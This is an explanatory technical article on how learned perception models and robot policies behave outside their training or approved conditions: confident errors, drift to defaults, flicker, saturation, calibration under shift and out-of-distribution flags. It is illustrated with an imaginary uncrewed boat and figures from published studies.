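# Learned models outside their nominal conditions, and the control code that acts on their outputs

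## How learned models and fixed control code fit together

Driverless cars, drones, uncrewed boats and some aircraft systems combine learned components with control code. A learned component is a part whose behaviour engineers fitted to data, such as a neural network that finds ships in camera images. Control code is hand-written logic that turns inputs into commands by fixed rules, such as cutting the throttle when an obstacle is close. The learned component estimates something about the world, and the control code acts on the estimate. Engineers divide the work this way because nobody knows how to write rules that recognise a ship from raw pixels, whereas a rule for cutting the throttle takes one line and an inspector can check it.

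Designers specify the conditions in which they expect such a system to work normally, called its nominal conditions. All other conditions are off-nominal, such as thick fog, a dirty lens, or an object missing from the training data. In off-nominal conditions, the network still produces numbers and the control code still turns them into commands.

### From sensor to vehicle

*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes an autonomous system as a chain of four stages: sense, understand, decide and act. An imaginary uncrewed boat, built from ordinary parts, illustrates what each stage passes to the next.

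The boat's camera delivers ten pictures (frames) a second, each a grid of a few million brightness and colour values. A neural network, the detector, reduces each frame to a score between 0 and 1 for the presence of an obstacle ahead and a range to it in metres. The rest of the chain receives only these two numbers, so it has no access to anything else in the picture, such as smoke or a person waving.

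Single-frame outputs flicker, so most vehicles next pass them through a state estimator, code that combines measurements over time into one estimate of quantities such as position and speed. The classic example, the Kalman filter, predicts the object's current position from its last estimate, compares the prediction with the new measurement, and moves the estimate part of the way towards that measurement. According to *Visual Trajectory Prediction of Vessels for Inland Navigation* (2025), camera systems for ships follow this pattern, detecting objects in each frame and then tracking them over many frames. The example boat uses a counter instead, and its decision logic sets the throttle to neutral when the score is at least 0.8 for three consecutive frames and the range is under 100 m.

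"Neutral" then goes to the motor controller, the actuator end of the chain, and the propeller stops driving the boat, which coasts because neutral does not brake it. The boat takes its next pictures from a new position and at a new speed, so its action has changed its next inputs. Engineers call this a closed loop.

Real vessels have more elaborate decision logic. *Foundation models on the bridge* (Christensen, Tufte and colleagues, 2025) describes a common design in which a planner receives tracks of nearby ships from radar and from the ships' own radio broadcasts. The planner simulates a limited set of courses and speeds and scores each one for collision risk, breaches of the collision regulations and effort. All of this is geometric, so a planner of this type can steer around a burning ship as it would around any other, but nothing in its inputs indicates that fire calls for a wider berth.

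A learned component can also send the control code a validity flag with its estimate, showing whether the inputs lie inside the conditions for which the designers built the model. *Towards On-Board Implementation of ML-Based Helicopter Weight Estimator* (2026) specifies such a flag so that downstream code can discard the weight when the flag is false. The example boat has no such flag, so its code cannot distinguish a low score caused by open water from one caused by a scene the network handles badly.

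### A fixed function whose answers may be wrong

Most neural networks in vehicles give the same output whenever they receive the same input, although people often call them "probabilistic" and conclude that they behave randomly. After training, engineers freeze the network's internal numbers, which makes it a fixed function from input to output. Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues (2025) note in *A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* that most AI systems have been static mappings like this, although recurrent networks, for instance, carry a memory from one input to the next. (Language models, which usually pick words by sampling, can differ from run to run.) Pai (2025) points out in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* that a static network that errs on an input will make the same error whenever that input returns. Running the boat's detector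 twice on the same frame therefore cannot reveal an error.

"Probabilistic" properly means that the output, such as the score of 0.8, is a statistical estimate extrapolated from examples and may be wrong. Training does not guarantee that the score is calibrated, meaning that obstacles are present in 80% of the frames that score 0.8.

If the network is fixed, the chance in its "failure probability" has to come from somewhere else, and it comes from the world. Pai defines the failure probability of a model $f$ as

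$$\Pr(f(x) \neq y) = \sum_{x} \mathbf{1}_f(x)\,\Pr(x)$$

where $y$ is the right answer for input $x$, $\mathbf{1}_f(x)$ is 1 if the model gets $x$ wrong and 0 if it gets it right, and $\Pr(x)$ is how often $x$ turns up. Suppose the boat's detector fails on every frame with low sun in the lens and on one in 200 of the others. In summer, with glare in 1% of frames, its error rate is about 1.5%. In December, with glare in 20% of frames, it is about 20%. The network is the same in both months. An accuracy figure always belongs to a model and a mix of inputs together.

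### Approved conditions and training data

Regulators deal with this by approving a system to operate only in a written list of conditions, called its operational design domain. The concept comes from road vehicles, where the standard wording, which *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (2026) reproduces, covers environment, geography, time of day and features of the road and traffic. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency has since extended the concept to any AI component, as *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026) explains.

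The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted a code for autonomous cargo ships in May 2026, according to its announcement, *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026). Under IMO's *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026), each system has its own design domain and the ship as a whole has an "operational envelope". If one system is outside its domain but the ship is still within its envelope, the ship is in a degraded state. A ship that cannot stay within the envelope should enter a predefined fallback state, which for a small boat might mean stopping or holding position. The code is voluntary and excludes warships. It invites governments to apply it "as far as practicable" to ships below 500 gross tonnage, which would include a vessel like the example boat.

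Under the code, each system should also be able to detect whether it is operating inside its domain. This is fairly easy for wind speed or position, which instruments measure, but much harder for a learned component because, as Christensen and colleagues put it, a model's region of competence is implicit in its training data. Unlike a conventional weight formula, a fitted model does not come with a required output for every input, and engineers tend to choose fitted models for tasks where nobody can write the full specification.

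The other boundary, then, is the training data. Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it meets in use. *Investigating the Robustness of Knowledge Tracing Models* (2025) sorts shifts by which part of the joint probability of inputs $X$ and answers $Y$ has changed:

- Covariate shift: the inputs change, but the right answer for any given input does not. $P(X)$ moves and $P(Y|X)$ stays. Winter glare on the boat's lens is a case.
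- Label shift: the classes turn up in new proportions, while each class looks as it did before. $P(Y)$ moves and $P(X|Y)$ stays. On regatta day the harbour holds forty kayaks for every ferry.
- Concept shift, or concept drift: the same input now has a different right answer. $P(Y|X)$ moves and $P(X)$ stays. If a mechanic remounts the camera a metre higher, a hull at a given height in the picture is no longer at the distance it used to be.

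Real changes rarely fit only one of these types; the higher camera also alters the pictures a little. The terms are also used differently, and Hodge and colleagues count the arrival of an entirely new class as label shift. In Pai's sum, covariate and label shift change how often each input occurs, and concept shift changes which outputs count as wrong.

An out-of-distribution input is a single input that differs from the training data by some stated measure. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) used brightness, saturation, entropy and the quantity of edges in a picture. A photograph of an unfamiliar object in good light can look ordinary by those measures.

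Being inside the approved domain and being inside the training data are thus separate properties. For example, the boat might be approved for one harbour, in daylight, with at least a kilometre of visibility, while its developers might have photographed yachts and ferries there over one summer, often staying until dusk.

| | Resembles the training data | Unlike the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the approved domain | A motor yacht on a clear July afternoon | A diver's flag on a small float, that same afternoon |
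| Outside the approved domain | A motor yacht at dusk, often photographed although the approval covers daylight only | A tug at night in thick fog |

The diver's flag is the difficult case because the situation satisfies every item on the written list. It is also realistic, since Christensen and colleagues name diver-down flags and fire among the hazards typically missing from ship detectors' training data. Hodge and colleagues give a road equivalent, a rare European traffic sign that appears in only a few training images. By contrast, a Chinese sign would be outside the approved domain of a car developed for the European market.

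Dario and colleagues worked with a public set of 12,212 synthetic images for training networks to find runways during landing. The operating domain they specified required the aircraft to be inside a cone of normal approach paths. Only about 64% of the training images met that condition, and the team removed the rest before training.

Even together, the two boundaries do not show where a model is right. On 2,212 further pictures of runways new to the network, it made an error in about 20% of cases, by a strict standard for how closely its box had to fit the runway. Calculated from the published figures, the error rate was just under 20% inside the approach cone and about 22% outside it, although the network had trained on no pictures from outside. The written boundary therefore barely separated good answers from bad ones. This was a small network on synthetic images, and the check covered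 only the aircraft's position and attitude, so the similar error rates may not carry over to other systems. Some changes to the image itself had a larger effect. Artificial fog raised the error rate to between 24% and 29%, and the heaviest camera noise raised it to 82%.

### Why average accuracy does not settle safety

Some wrong estimates will therefore reach the control code, even in approved conditions. A safety assessment has to establish whether the whole system (detector, code, motor and boat) stays safe when an estimate is wrong. Pai's worked example shows why good average accuracy is not enough to establish this.

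The example is an aircraft system that warns the crew when a taxiing plane approaches a no-entry sign. A camera feeds a sign-detecting network, a fixed rule confirms a sign if at least 6 of 12 successive images contain a detection, and a controller then raises the alert. The safety assessment allows the learned part, confirmation rule included, to miss a sign in at most 2 of 10,000 taxi operations. If the network misses each image with probability $p$, independently of the others, a sign goes unconfirmed when 7 or more of the 12 images are misses:

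$$\Pr(\text{missed sign}) = \sum_{i=7}^{12} \binom{12}{i}\, p^{i}(1-p)^{12-i}$$

With $p = 0.1$ this comes to about 5 in 100,000, well within the target, which is met up to about $p = 0.124$. So even a detector that is wrong on one image in ten appears to be good enough when a simple rule acts on its output.

The calculation assumes that the network's misses on successive images are independent. Successive frames show almost the same scene, and a fixed function gives nearly identical answers to nearly identical inputs. Pai acknowledges that the images are not independent, and holds that the assumption may be used to set a requirement but not to verify that a finished system meets it. The restriction matters because a network with the same 10% miss rate could fail on every image in one taxi operation out of ten. The system would then miss one sign in ten, 500 times the allowed rate, with the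 same average accuracy.

The boat's three-frame rule has the same weakness. At 5 metres a second, the boat covers its last 100 metres in 20 seconds, which gives the detector 200 frames. If the detector misses 5% of them at random, it will almost certainly get three good frames in a row within the first second. But if the diver's flag scores 0.4 in every frame, the rule is never met. A high accuracy figure can hide the opposite error just as easily. Three frames of sun glitter scoring 0.85, with a range output of 60 metres, put the boat in neutral, perhaps in front of a ferry. With only those three frames wrong out of 36,000 in an hour, the detector's accuracy for that hour is still above 99.99%.

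Some designs add runtime assurance, a trusted monitor that can override or replace an untrusted controller, but the monitor also relies on measurements that may be wrong. Ullrich and colleagues point out that recent machine-learning work uses "stability" mainly to mean performance that holds up when the dataset shifts, whereas control engineers use it for the behaviour of a dynamic system. Accuracy on stored images can only be evidence of stability in the machine-learning sense. Once the example boat has gone into neutral, it loses steerage, and the current may swing it until the camera points at empty water. The score then correctly falls, although the obstacle is still 40 metres away.

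## What a model outputs when inputs leave its training range

When the example boat swung round in the current, its detector gave a correct score for the wrong patch of water. A scene unlike any photograph the detector's developers took is a harder case. The network still outputs a score and a range for it. Researchers have documented five patterns in such outputs: confident error, drift towards a constant default output, flicker between different outputs on successive frames, saturation at an extreme value, and correct generalisation.

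### Confident error

Many networks consist largely of ReLU units, which output their input if it is positive and zero otherwise. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) proves that such classifiers assign a probability close to 1 to a single class when inputs are far from the training data in almost any direction.

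The proof starts from the fact that each unit is either on or off. While that pattern of on and off stays the same, the network only multiplies and adds, so its output is a linear function of the input plus an offset. There are finitely many patterns, and each one holds within its own region of the input space. If an input $x$ grows in fixed proportion, to $2x$, $3x$ and so on, it crosses a limited number of regions and then stays in the last one for good. In that region, the score for class $k$ at the input $\alpha x$ is

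$$f_k(\alpha x) = \alpha\,(v_k \cdot x) + a_k$$

where $v_k$ and $a_k$ are constants. The gap between the scores of two classes therefore grows in proportion to the distance $\alpha$, apart from a fixed offset.

Classifiers usually turn scores into confidences with the softmax function. For two classes separated by a gap $g$, the confidence in the leading class is $1/(1+e^{-g})$, so a gap of 0.5 gives 62%. Ignoring the offset, the gap grows to 5 at ten times the distance and 10 at twenty times, which raises the confidence to 99.3% and 99.995%. The confidence rises without any new evidence for the leading class. The theorem's only condition is that no two classes share the same $v_k$ in the outer region, and Hein and colleagues consider a violation hardly imaginable in a normally trained network.

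Two common safeguards, temperature scaling and reject options, miss these errors. Temperature scaling divides every score by a constant before the softmax. Dividing by 2 reduces the gap of 5 to 2.5 and lowers the confidence to 92%, but the confidence returns to 99.3% for an input twice as far away. A reject option withholds answers below some confidence, so it lets these high-confidence errors through. Radial basis function networks are an older design whose units respond only near stored training examples. Far from the data, all their scores fade and the confidence approaches an even split between the classes. For ReLU networks, *Preventing Arbitrarily High Confidence on Far-Away Data in Point-Estimated Discriminative Neural Networks* (2023) proposes an extra class and proves that it dominates the original ones far from the data.

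### Drift towards a default answer

With images and text, Kang, Setlur and colleagues (2023), in *Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably*, found nearly the opposite. As inputs became less like the training data, outputs tended to move towards a single constant, which was often close to the best guess available without any input at all. They call this guess the optimal constant solution:

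$$f^{*} = \arg\min_{c}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathcal{L}(c, y_i)$$

Here $y_1, \dots, y_N$ are the correct answers in the training set, and $\mathcal{L}$ is the loss, the penalty that training minimises. For a network trained on squared error, $f^{*}$ is the average of these answers. For an ordinary classifier, it is the share of each class in the training data.

The team trained networks on eight datasets, with three loss functions, and tested them on blurred, noisy or restyled inputs and on inputs from new sources. To measure how unusual each test set was, they trained a simple classifier to tell it apart from the training data. The more easily the classifier could separate the two, the closer the networks' outputs generally came to the constant.

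Their explanation is that training aligns each layer's weights with the features that training inputs produce. Unfamiliar inputs produce features that match those weights poorly, so the signal shrinks from layer to layer. The output then depends mostly on the network's biases, the constants each layer adds regardless of input, which together produced a value close to $f^{*}$.

Whether such a default is safe depends on the training set. If 10% of the boat's training frames contained an obstacle, at an average range of 120 metres, then in thickening fog the score would drift towards 0.1 and the range towards 120 metres. The control code would treat both values as indicating clear water and keep the throttle open.

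Kang and colleagues showed that a designer can sometimes choose the default that a network's outputs drift toward on unfamiliar inputs. In their example, a system earns 1 point for naming the right one of ten classes, loses 4 for naming a wrong one and gets 0 for abstaining. A network trained to predict these rewards has a default of $0.1 \times 1 + 0.9 \times (-4) = -3.5$ for every class and 0 for abstaining, so it abstains more often as its outputs drift toward these values. It did so on four datasets, while a standard classifier, whose training labels never include "abstain", almost never abstained and scored much worse on unfamiliar inputs.

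The two findings are compatible because they concern different inputs. Hein and colleagues' theorem describes inputs that grow without limit. Pixel values have a fixed maximum, so the theorem does not directly apply to images, as Hein and colleagues note, but the same idea can still produce high-confidence errors on them. Kang and colleagues' theory confines inputs to a ball of radius one, and their experiments use images and text. A pressure reading ten times too high, given to an engine model, is closer to the first case, and a camera image taken in fog is closer to the second.

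The drift has exceptions. Kang and colleagues trained a network to estimate people's ages from their faces. Its predictions drifted towards the default when they blurred the faces, but rose steadily when they added impulse noise, which scatters stray bright and dark pixels. They suspect the network had learned to treat uneven texture as wrinkles. Images deliberately altered to fool a classifier also moved its outputs away from the default. They do not yet have a rule for predicting when the drift will occur.

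Robots can also get stuck on a default when the input is familiar. Cowling (2026), in *Does Validation Loss Predict Real-Robot Success?*, ran 930 trials of four learned policies on a small robot arm that had to pick up a ball and drop it in a basket. A policy is a learned component that outputs actions directly, leaving less for control code to do. In the most common failure, the arm never left its rest position. This ended 96% of the trials of one method, Diffusion Policy, when the training demonstrations included the pause before the human operator first moved. Cutting out the pause raised that method's success from 2 of 40 trials to 34 of 70. The training data had paired an arm at rest with staying still. This default can sustain itself in a closed loop, since an arm that does not move gets nearly the same picture again.

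### Flicker

With a fixed threshold such as the boat's 0.8, a score that wavers between 0.78 and 0.82 makes the detection appear and disappear. *Albireo* (2026), which describes a video-detection system, lists partial occlusion, motion blur and changes of light or scale among the causes of such wavering.

A regular disturbance can produce much larger swings in a model's output. In *PaniCar*, Feldman, Shams and colleagues (2025) used the front camera of a Tesla Model 3 to film a parked car with emergency lights on its roof, first with the lights off and then with them flashing. They ran four publicly available detectors on the footage. Confidence that the object was a car stayed above 0.9 with the lights off, but in at least three of the detectors it repeatedly fell below 0.4 with the lights flashing. In footage from another camera, the confidence oscillated at about 1.3 cycles a second, the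 same frequency that a light sensor measured in the lamp.

The work by Feldman and colleagues came after 16 crashes in which Teslas on Autopilot hit parked emergency vehicles. It is not publicly known whether a learned model was at fault. The researchers report that driver distraction has been identified as a primary cause, and they had no access to Tesla's detector.

Three common trackers, which link detections across frames, failed to bridge the detection gaps in Feldman and colleagues' footage. *Albireo* describes how a tracker can even lengthen a gap, because it deletes an object after one missed frame and then requires several new detections before reporting it again. The system therefore keeps an object for up to two missed frames if it was recently detected with high confidence. Windows of five or eight frames reduced accuracy because outdated boxes stayed on the screen.

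Labels can also flicker, as they did for the pedestrian an Uber test car killed in 2018. Fixed rules and the human operator also contributed to that crash. *Understanding Temporal Semantic Stability in Open-Vocabulary UAV Perception through Metric 3D Fusion* (2026) measured the share of pixels in drone video whose label changed from one sampled frame to the next, and found 16% to 29% across three methods. The drone's own movement accounts for some of this, but correcting for it in five scenes reduced one method's flicker only from 30% to 26%.

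### Saturation at an extreme value

The linear growth that causes confident errors in classifiers also affects networks that output a quantity. For example, a network might steer a boat by converting its distance from the planned track into a rudder angle. If each further metre adds 2 degrees in the network's outermost region, a faulty position reading of 200 metres off track produces a command of about 400 degrees. The rudder stops at 35 degrees, so the boat turns as hard as it can. Many networks end in a function that squeezes the output into a fixed range, which keeps the command valid but still leaves it at the limit.

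There is less published evidence for this pattern than for the others. *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026), which tests robot arms with cameras in new positions, lists commands beyond the arm's physical reach as one of three main causes of the remaining failures.

### Correct generalisation

Models often still work on inputs outside their training range. In *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark for robot arms, policies succeeded in 90–100% of trials under new shadows, new colour temperatures and a 500-fold range of light intensity. On a real robot, *WLA³* (2026) reports 81.9% average success over six tasks with unfamiliar object positions, lighting and backgrounds, 15.7 percentage points above a strong earlier model, π0.5.

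A system can also cope with new conditions because the model's input has hardly changed. *Camera equalisation of an 11.5x drop in environmental illuminance* (2026) tested four policies on a real robot arm in 80 trials, at the light level of the training demonstrations and at about one eleventh of it. The recorded images were barely darker, because the cameras had compensated. A good result in such a test mainly shows how well the camera compensates. The same policies might do worse with a fixed-exposure camera, or in a room too dark for the original cameras to compensate.

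A model can sometimes cope with unfamiliar inputs because a second sensor is less affected by the change. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) investigated why several simulated robot arms coped so well with altered lighting. They replaced the main camera's picture with solid black and left the wrist camera working. Three models still completed 43% to 67% of their tasks. With both cameras black, success fell almost to zero. The close-up wrist view had changed little under new lighting, and models without a wrist camera generally lost far more performance.

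### Severity sweeps

Engineers run a severity sweep to find where a model starts to fail. They take a set of test images, worsen one condition in steps and plot the error at each step. The scenes and the right answers stay the same, so any change in error comes from the condition. The 2019 benchmark ImageNet-C did this for image classifiers with synthetic snow, blur, pixelation and other corruptions.

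Levy Birkental, Mohammadi Ziabari and Alsahag (2026), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation*, swept fog over videos of small drones filmed from the ground. The standard fog model blends each pixel with grey:

$$I = J\,e^{-\beta d} + A\,(1 - e^{-\beta d})$$

where $J$ is the clear pixel, $d$ its distance from the camera, $A$ the brightness of the fog and $\beta$ its density. They used ten densities, from 0.05 to 0.14. Their measure was mean average precision, a score from 0 to 1 that rewards a detector for finding objects, placing boxes accurately and raising few false alarms.

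A detector trained only on clear images scored 96% lower in the thickest fog than in clear air. Most of the drop came between fog densities of 0.05 and 0.10. In one example frame, the detector found a drone at 0.05 and 0.06, with falling confidence, and missed it at every density from 0.07 upwards. A test with only one clear and one foggy condition could not have shown where the drop occurred.

A second copy of the model, trained on both clear and foggy images, scored up to 0.32 higher in fog but lost 9.1% of its clear-sky accuracy. Its performance still collapsed in the thickest fog. *A Task-Driven Evaluation of UAV Detection and Tracking under Synthetic Fog* (2026) found a similar benefit from mixed training. As fog thickened, the share of drones detected fell sharply after training on clear images alone and much more gradually after training on both.

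Levy Birkental and colleagues had no distance measurements for the first sweep, so they applied the most fog at the centre of the picture, where the camera operator had usually kept the drone. The fog densities therefore do not correspond to metres of visibility, and the curve shows how the detector fails as fog thickens better than it shows the visibility at which it would fail in real weather. They tested only one detector, YOLOv5m, but newer designs follow the same general trend. *Self-Aware Object Detection via Degradation Manifolds* (2026) reports that four detectors, including YOLOv11, all lost accuracy steadily as mixed image corruptions grew more severe.

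Real conditions are harder to vary in steps, but Feldman and colleagues did it with daylight by filming a car every 15 minutes as evening fell. When the car's emergency lights were flashing, one detector's lowest confidence was 0.95 in full daylight and 0.59 in darkness. When the lights were off, confidence stayed high at every light level. Separate tests of darkness with the lights off and of flashing lights at noon would have found little wrong.

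Fei and colleagues systematically tested pairs of changes on a simulated robot arm. The arm consistently succeeded less often than the results for single changes would predict if their effects were independent. Testing one change at a time can therefore make a model appear safer than it is.

### Robot policies under changed light, camera and layout

Vision-language-action models take camera images and a written instruction and output a robot's movements. Developers commonly test them on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks on which recent models score close to 100%. Fei and colleagues built the LIBERO-Plus benchmark from it, with 10,030 variations in seven categories. Wang, Rao and colleagues (2026) later ran six newer systems on LIBERO-Plus in *IndustrialVLA-Bench*. The table gives success rates in per cent for two models from each study.

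| What changed | π0 (Fei and colleagues) | OpenVLA-OFT (Fei and colleagues) | π0.5 (Wang and colleagues) | GR00T N1.7 (Wang and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.2 | 97.1 | 96.5 | 97.9 |
| Lighting | 85.0 | 88.7 | 96.8 | 94.9 |
| Background | 81.4 | 93.3 | 95.8 | 93.7 |
| Image noise | 79.0 | 75.8 | 87.1 | 84.4 |
| Object layout | 68.9 | 74.2 | 86.5 | 74.9 |
| Camera position | 13.8 | 56.4 | 70.6 | 64.4 |
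| Arm's starting pose | 6.0 | 31.9 | 75.1 | 38.4 |

π0.5 improved greatly on its predecessor π0, most of all in the last two rows, but those rows are still the weakest for the newer models too. Wang and colleagues' six systems averaged 95% success under new lighting, 60% from new starting poses and 58% with a moved camera.

The likely reason is geometric. Dimmer light changes a cup's colour in the picture but not its position. After the camera moves, the same position in the picture corresponds to a different place on the table, but the arm still reaches for the old place. Remounting the boat's camera a metre higher had the same effect on its range estimates. *VLA Models Are More Generalizable Than You Think* (2025) also traces most of the drop in performance to the part of the model that represents space, and reports that the weakness persists in models trained on millions of demonstrations.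 An extreme case is the model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Changes in lighting, background and noise each lowered its success rate by less than 2 percentage points, but after camera changes it succeeded in only 9.8% of attempts.

In Fei and colleagues' tests, clutter around the target reduced several models' success only slightly, whereas moving the target reduced it a great deal. When the team changed the instruction to name a different object in the same scene, success fell nearly to zero, and the arm tended to carry out the original task. Fei and colleagues conclude that the models had memorised positions and movements. These memorised movements act as a kind of default output, though they look purposeful.

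Performance in unchanged conditions was a poor guide to performance under the changes. Wang and colleagues' six systems were within 1.6 percentage points of one another on the standard tasks but 14.6 points apart on average under the changes. Xiaomi-Robotics-0, the best on the standard tasks, had the second-lowest average under the changes. The rank correlation between the two averages was −0.37, although six systems are too few to establish an inverse relationship.

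More varied training data helps with the conditions it covers. Fei and colleagues retrained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on over 20,000 varied simulated demonstrations, and its success rate rose from 55.6% to 92.8% with moved cameras, but only from 21.7% to 30.3% with new starting poses.

Tests on physical robots show a similar dependence on camera and task, though with far fewer trials. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) tested a policy trained for robustness to camera position, using camera positions absent from its training. The policy succeeded in all 30 attempts at a laptop-lid task but in only 14 of 30 at a headphone-stand task, which needs finer alignment.

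On real hardware, however, changes in lighting can make a policy fail more often. *VLA-REPLICA* (2026) reports that switching off the lamps inside a test enclosure cut the success rate of ACT, a small policy, from 60% to 7% at folding a towel. π0.5 was more robust, but it also did worse on all three tasks with the lamps off.

### Equal test scores, different behaviour

Two models that differ only in their random seed can behave differently outside nominal conditions. The seed determines the random numbers training starts from and the order in which it presents examples. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020), in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning*, trained 50 image classifiers that differed only in their seeds. On ordinary test images, their accuracy averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 percentage points. On heavily pixelated images,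 it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than twenty times as large. A classifier's accuracy on ordinary images barely predicted its rank on the pixelated ones.

D'Amour and colleagues call the cause underspecification: many different solutions do equally well on the training data and the test, and the random seed determines which one the engineers get. In the boat's harbour, one detector might rely on the shape of a hull and another on the white wake. If every vessel in the photographs was under way, both would score the same, but only the first would detect a yacht at anchor.

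The differences can extend to confidence. D'Amour and colleagues trained ten copies of a model that detects eye disease in photographs of the retina. Two of them had nearly identical calibration on the four types of camera in the training data but clearly different calibration on a fifth.

Cowling's robot trials show the same problem in a current policy. Four copies of SmolVLA, a small vision-language-action model, learned from the same 200 demonstrations with different random seeds. Their errors on held-out demonstrations differed by about 1%. On the real arm, in a room dimmer than the one where the demonstrations were recorded, they started moving in 2, 3, 6 and 10 out of 10 trials. The held-out demonstrations could not have revealed this difference, because in all of them a human had already moved the arm.

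Held-out error was also a poor guide to success when comparing different policies. In Cowling's study, the Diffusion Policy that usually stayed at rest had the lowest held-out error but succeeded in only 3 of 110 trials. Cowling scored it over fewer future steps than the others, which lowered its error somewhat. But SmolVLA and π0.5 were scored over equal numbers of steps, and after 200 demonstrations they had errors of 4.98 and 5.11 and success rates of 38% and 73%. Once the arm had started moving, they succeeded about equally often.

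Ten trials per copy is few, and robot results are not very repeatable. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026), the study that supplied Cowling's robot data, ran the same trained policies twice on the same ball positions, and the outcome changed in 40 of 120 cases. If all copies trained on the same data were equally good, differences as large as those between the SmolVLA copies would occur about 4% of the time, according to Cowling's statistical test. The differences between ACT seeds could be due to chance.

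Copies of a model trained with different random seeds can behave differently, and engineers can use this variation to choose a better one. *Emergent Dexterity via Diverse Resets and Large-Scale Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes simulated robots that learned to insert a peg into a hole. With some seeds, the policy learned to drop the peg above the hole and grasp it again, which depended on precise timing and tended to fail on the real robot. The team trained several policies, added random errors to their movements in simulation and kept the one that succeeded most often. Success in that test correlated well with success on the real robot.

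## How well a model can signal that it is out of range

Unlike the helicopter weight estimator, the boat's detector does not send a validity flag with each output. To add one, the developers need a quantity that the boat can compute under way and that changes when the detector starts making errors. One candidate is the confidence score that the detector already outputs.

### Calibration

A model is calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. To check this, engineers group its answers on a labelled test set by confidence and count the correct answers in each group. The table illustrates this check with invented figures for the boat's detector, assuming the same spread of confidences in clear weather and in fog.

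| Stated confidence | Frames in each weather | Right in clear weather | Right in fog |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 100 | 62% | 50% |
| 70% | 100 | 69% | 55% |
| 80% | 200 | 78% | 60% |
| 90% | 600 | 91% | 70% |

The expected calibration error (ECE) reduces such a table to the average gap between confidence and accuracy, weighted by group size:

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{s} \frac{|B_s|}{N}\,\bigl|\text{acc}(B_s)-\text{conf}(B_s)\bigr|$$

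Here $B_s$ is the set of frames in group $s$ and $N$ is the total number of frames. The error is 0.013 in clear weather and 0.185 in fog, where the detector is wrong on 30% of the frames it assigns 90% confidence.

A model's confidence can be uninformative even when its calibration error is low. As Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) point out in *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, a model that outputs the overall frequency of an event for every input is perfectly calibrated. If one frame in ten contains an obstacle, a detector that outputs 0.1 for every frame is perfectly calibrated but useless for steering.

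### How calibration changes under shift

Ovadia and colleagues ran an early large comparison of calibration under distribution shift. They distorted test images in 16 ways at five strengths, and accuracy and calibration both worsened as the distortion grew. Temperature scaling worked well on undistorted images, but the calibration error still rose significantly with distortion because engineers choose the scaling constant using undistorted images. Ensembles, which average the predictions of several separately trained copies of a network, had the lowest error under strong distortion, and five copies gave most of the benefit.

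Older networks were generally overconfident, but some newer ones are underconfident. *Beyond Overconfidence* (Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner, 2025) compared three newer image classifiers with three older ones. On ordinary images, the newer ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time but had a calibration error of 0.094 because its confidence was too low. An older model with 81.8% accuracy had an error of only 0.038. Distortion raises confidence relative to accuracy, so it reduced the newer models' underconfidence and lowered their calibration error, but it made the already overconfident older models extremely overconfident.

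The newer models' improvement thus comes from two errors that partly cancel, so correcting one can leave the other with nothing to offset it. Temperature scaling cut ConvNeXt's calibration error on ordinary images from 0.094 to 0.016. But for EVA, another of the newer models, it left the error under the strongest distortion 0.034 higher than with no correction. A developer who calibrates the boat's detector perfectly for July conditions may remove underconfidence that would have helped in November fog.

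Temperature scaling has the same weakness on satellite images. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), one model's calibration error under cloud was 0.400 before scaling and 0.403 after it. Ensembles helped only partly. Replacing the final layer with a Gaussian process roughly halved the overconfidence in heavy cloud, with similar accuracy.

*Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?* (Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports more encouraging results. The researchers trained 420 classifiers for eight tasks and tested them on realistic changes, such as a different hospital scanner or wildlife cameras in new places. Classifiers built on foundation models (large networks already trained on broad data) were consistently better calibrated than those trained from scratch, and ensembles of them did best overall. Methods that improved calibration under shift often worsened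 it in familiar conditions, so developers may have to choose which conditions matter more.

### The model's own confidence

Calibration describes large groups of answers, but a validity flag applies to a single frame. The simplest method raises the flag when the probability the network assigns to its most likely class falls below a threshold. Researchers often set the threshold so that 95% of familiar inputs pass.

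In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) tested this and similar methods on 14 image classifiers. At the 95% threshold, more than 60% of the unfamiliar images also passed. They argue that a better threshold cannot solve the problem, because low confidence reflects doubt about which known class fits, not whether any of them does. A network trained on cats and dogs may confidently classify an aeroplane as one of the two if the picture contains features that separate cats from dogs.

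Models can also report low confidence on familiar inputs. This happened with photographs that contained several known objects and came from the same collection as the training images. The boat's detector could likewise output 0.55 for an ordinary yacht half hidden by a pier and 0.85 for sun glitter.

### Disagreement within an ensemble

The developers could instead train five copies of the detector from different random seeds and run all five on each frame. The average becomes the estimate, and the spread becomes a measure of doubt. Ranges of 58, 59, 60, 61 and 62 metres would leave the flag down, whereas ranges of 35, 50, 60, 95 and 140 metres would raise it. For $M$ classifiers, a common measure of the spread is

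$$I = H(\bar q) - \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M} H(q_m)$$

where $q_m$ holds the class probabilities from copy $m$, $\bar q$ is their average, and the entropy $H$ measures how evenly a set of probabilities is spread. If all copies output the same probabilities, $I$ is zero, even when every copy is unsure. It is large when each copy is confident of a different class.

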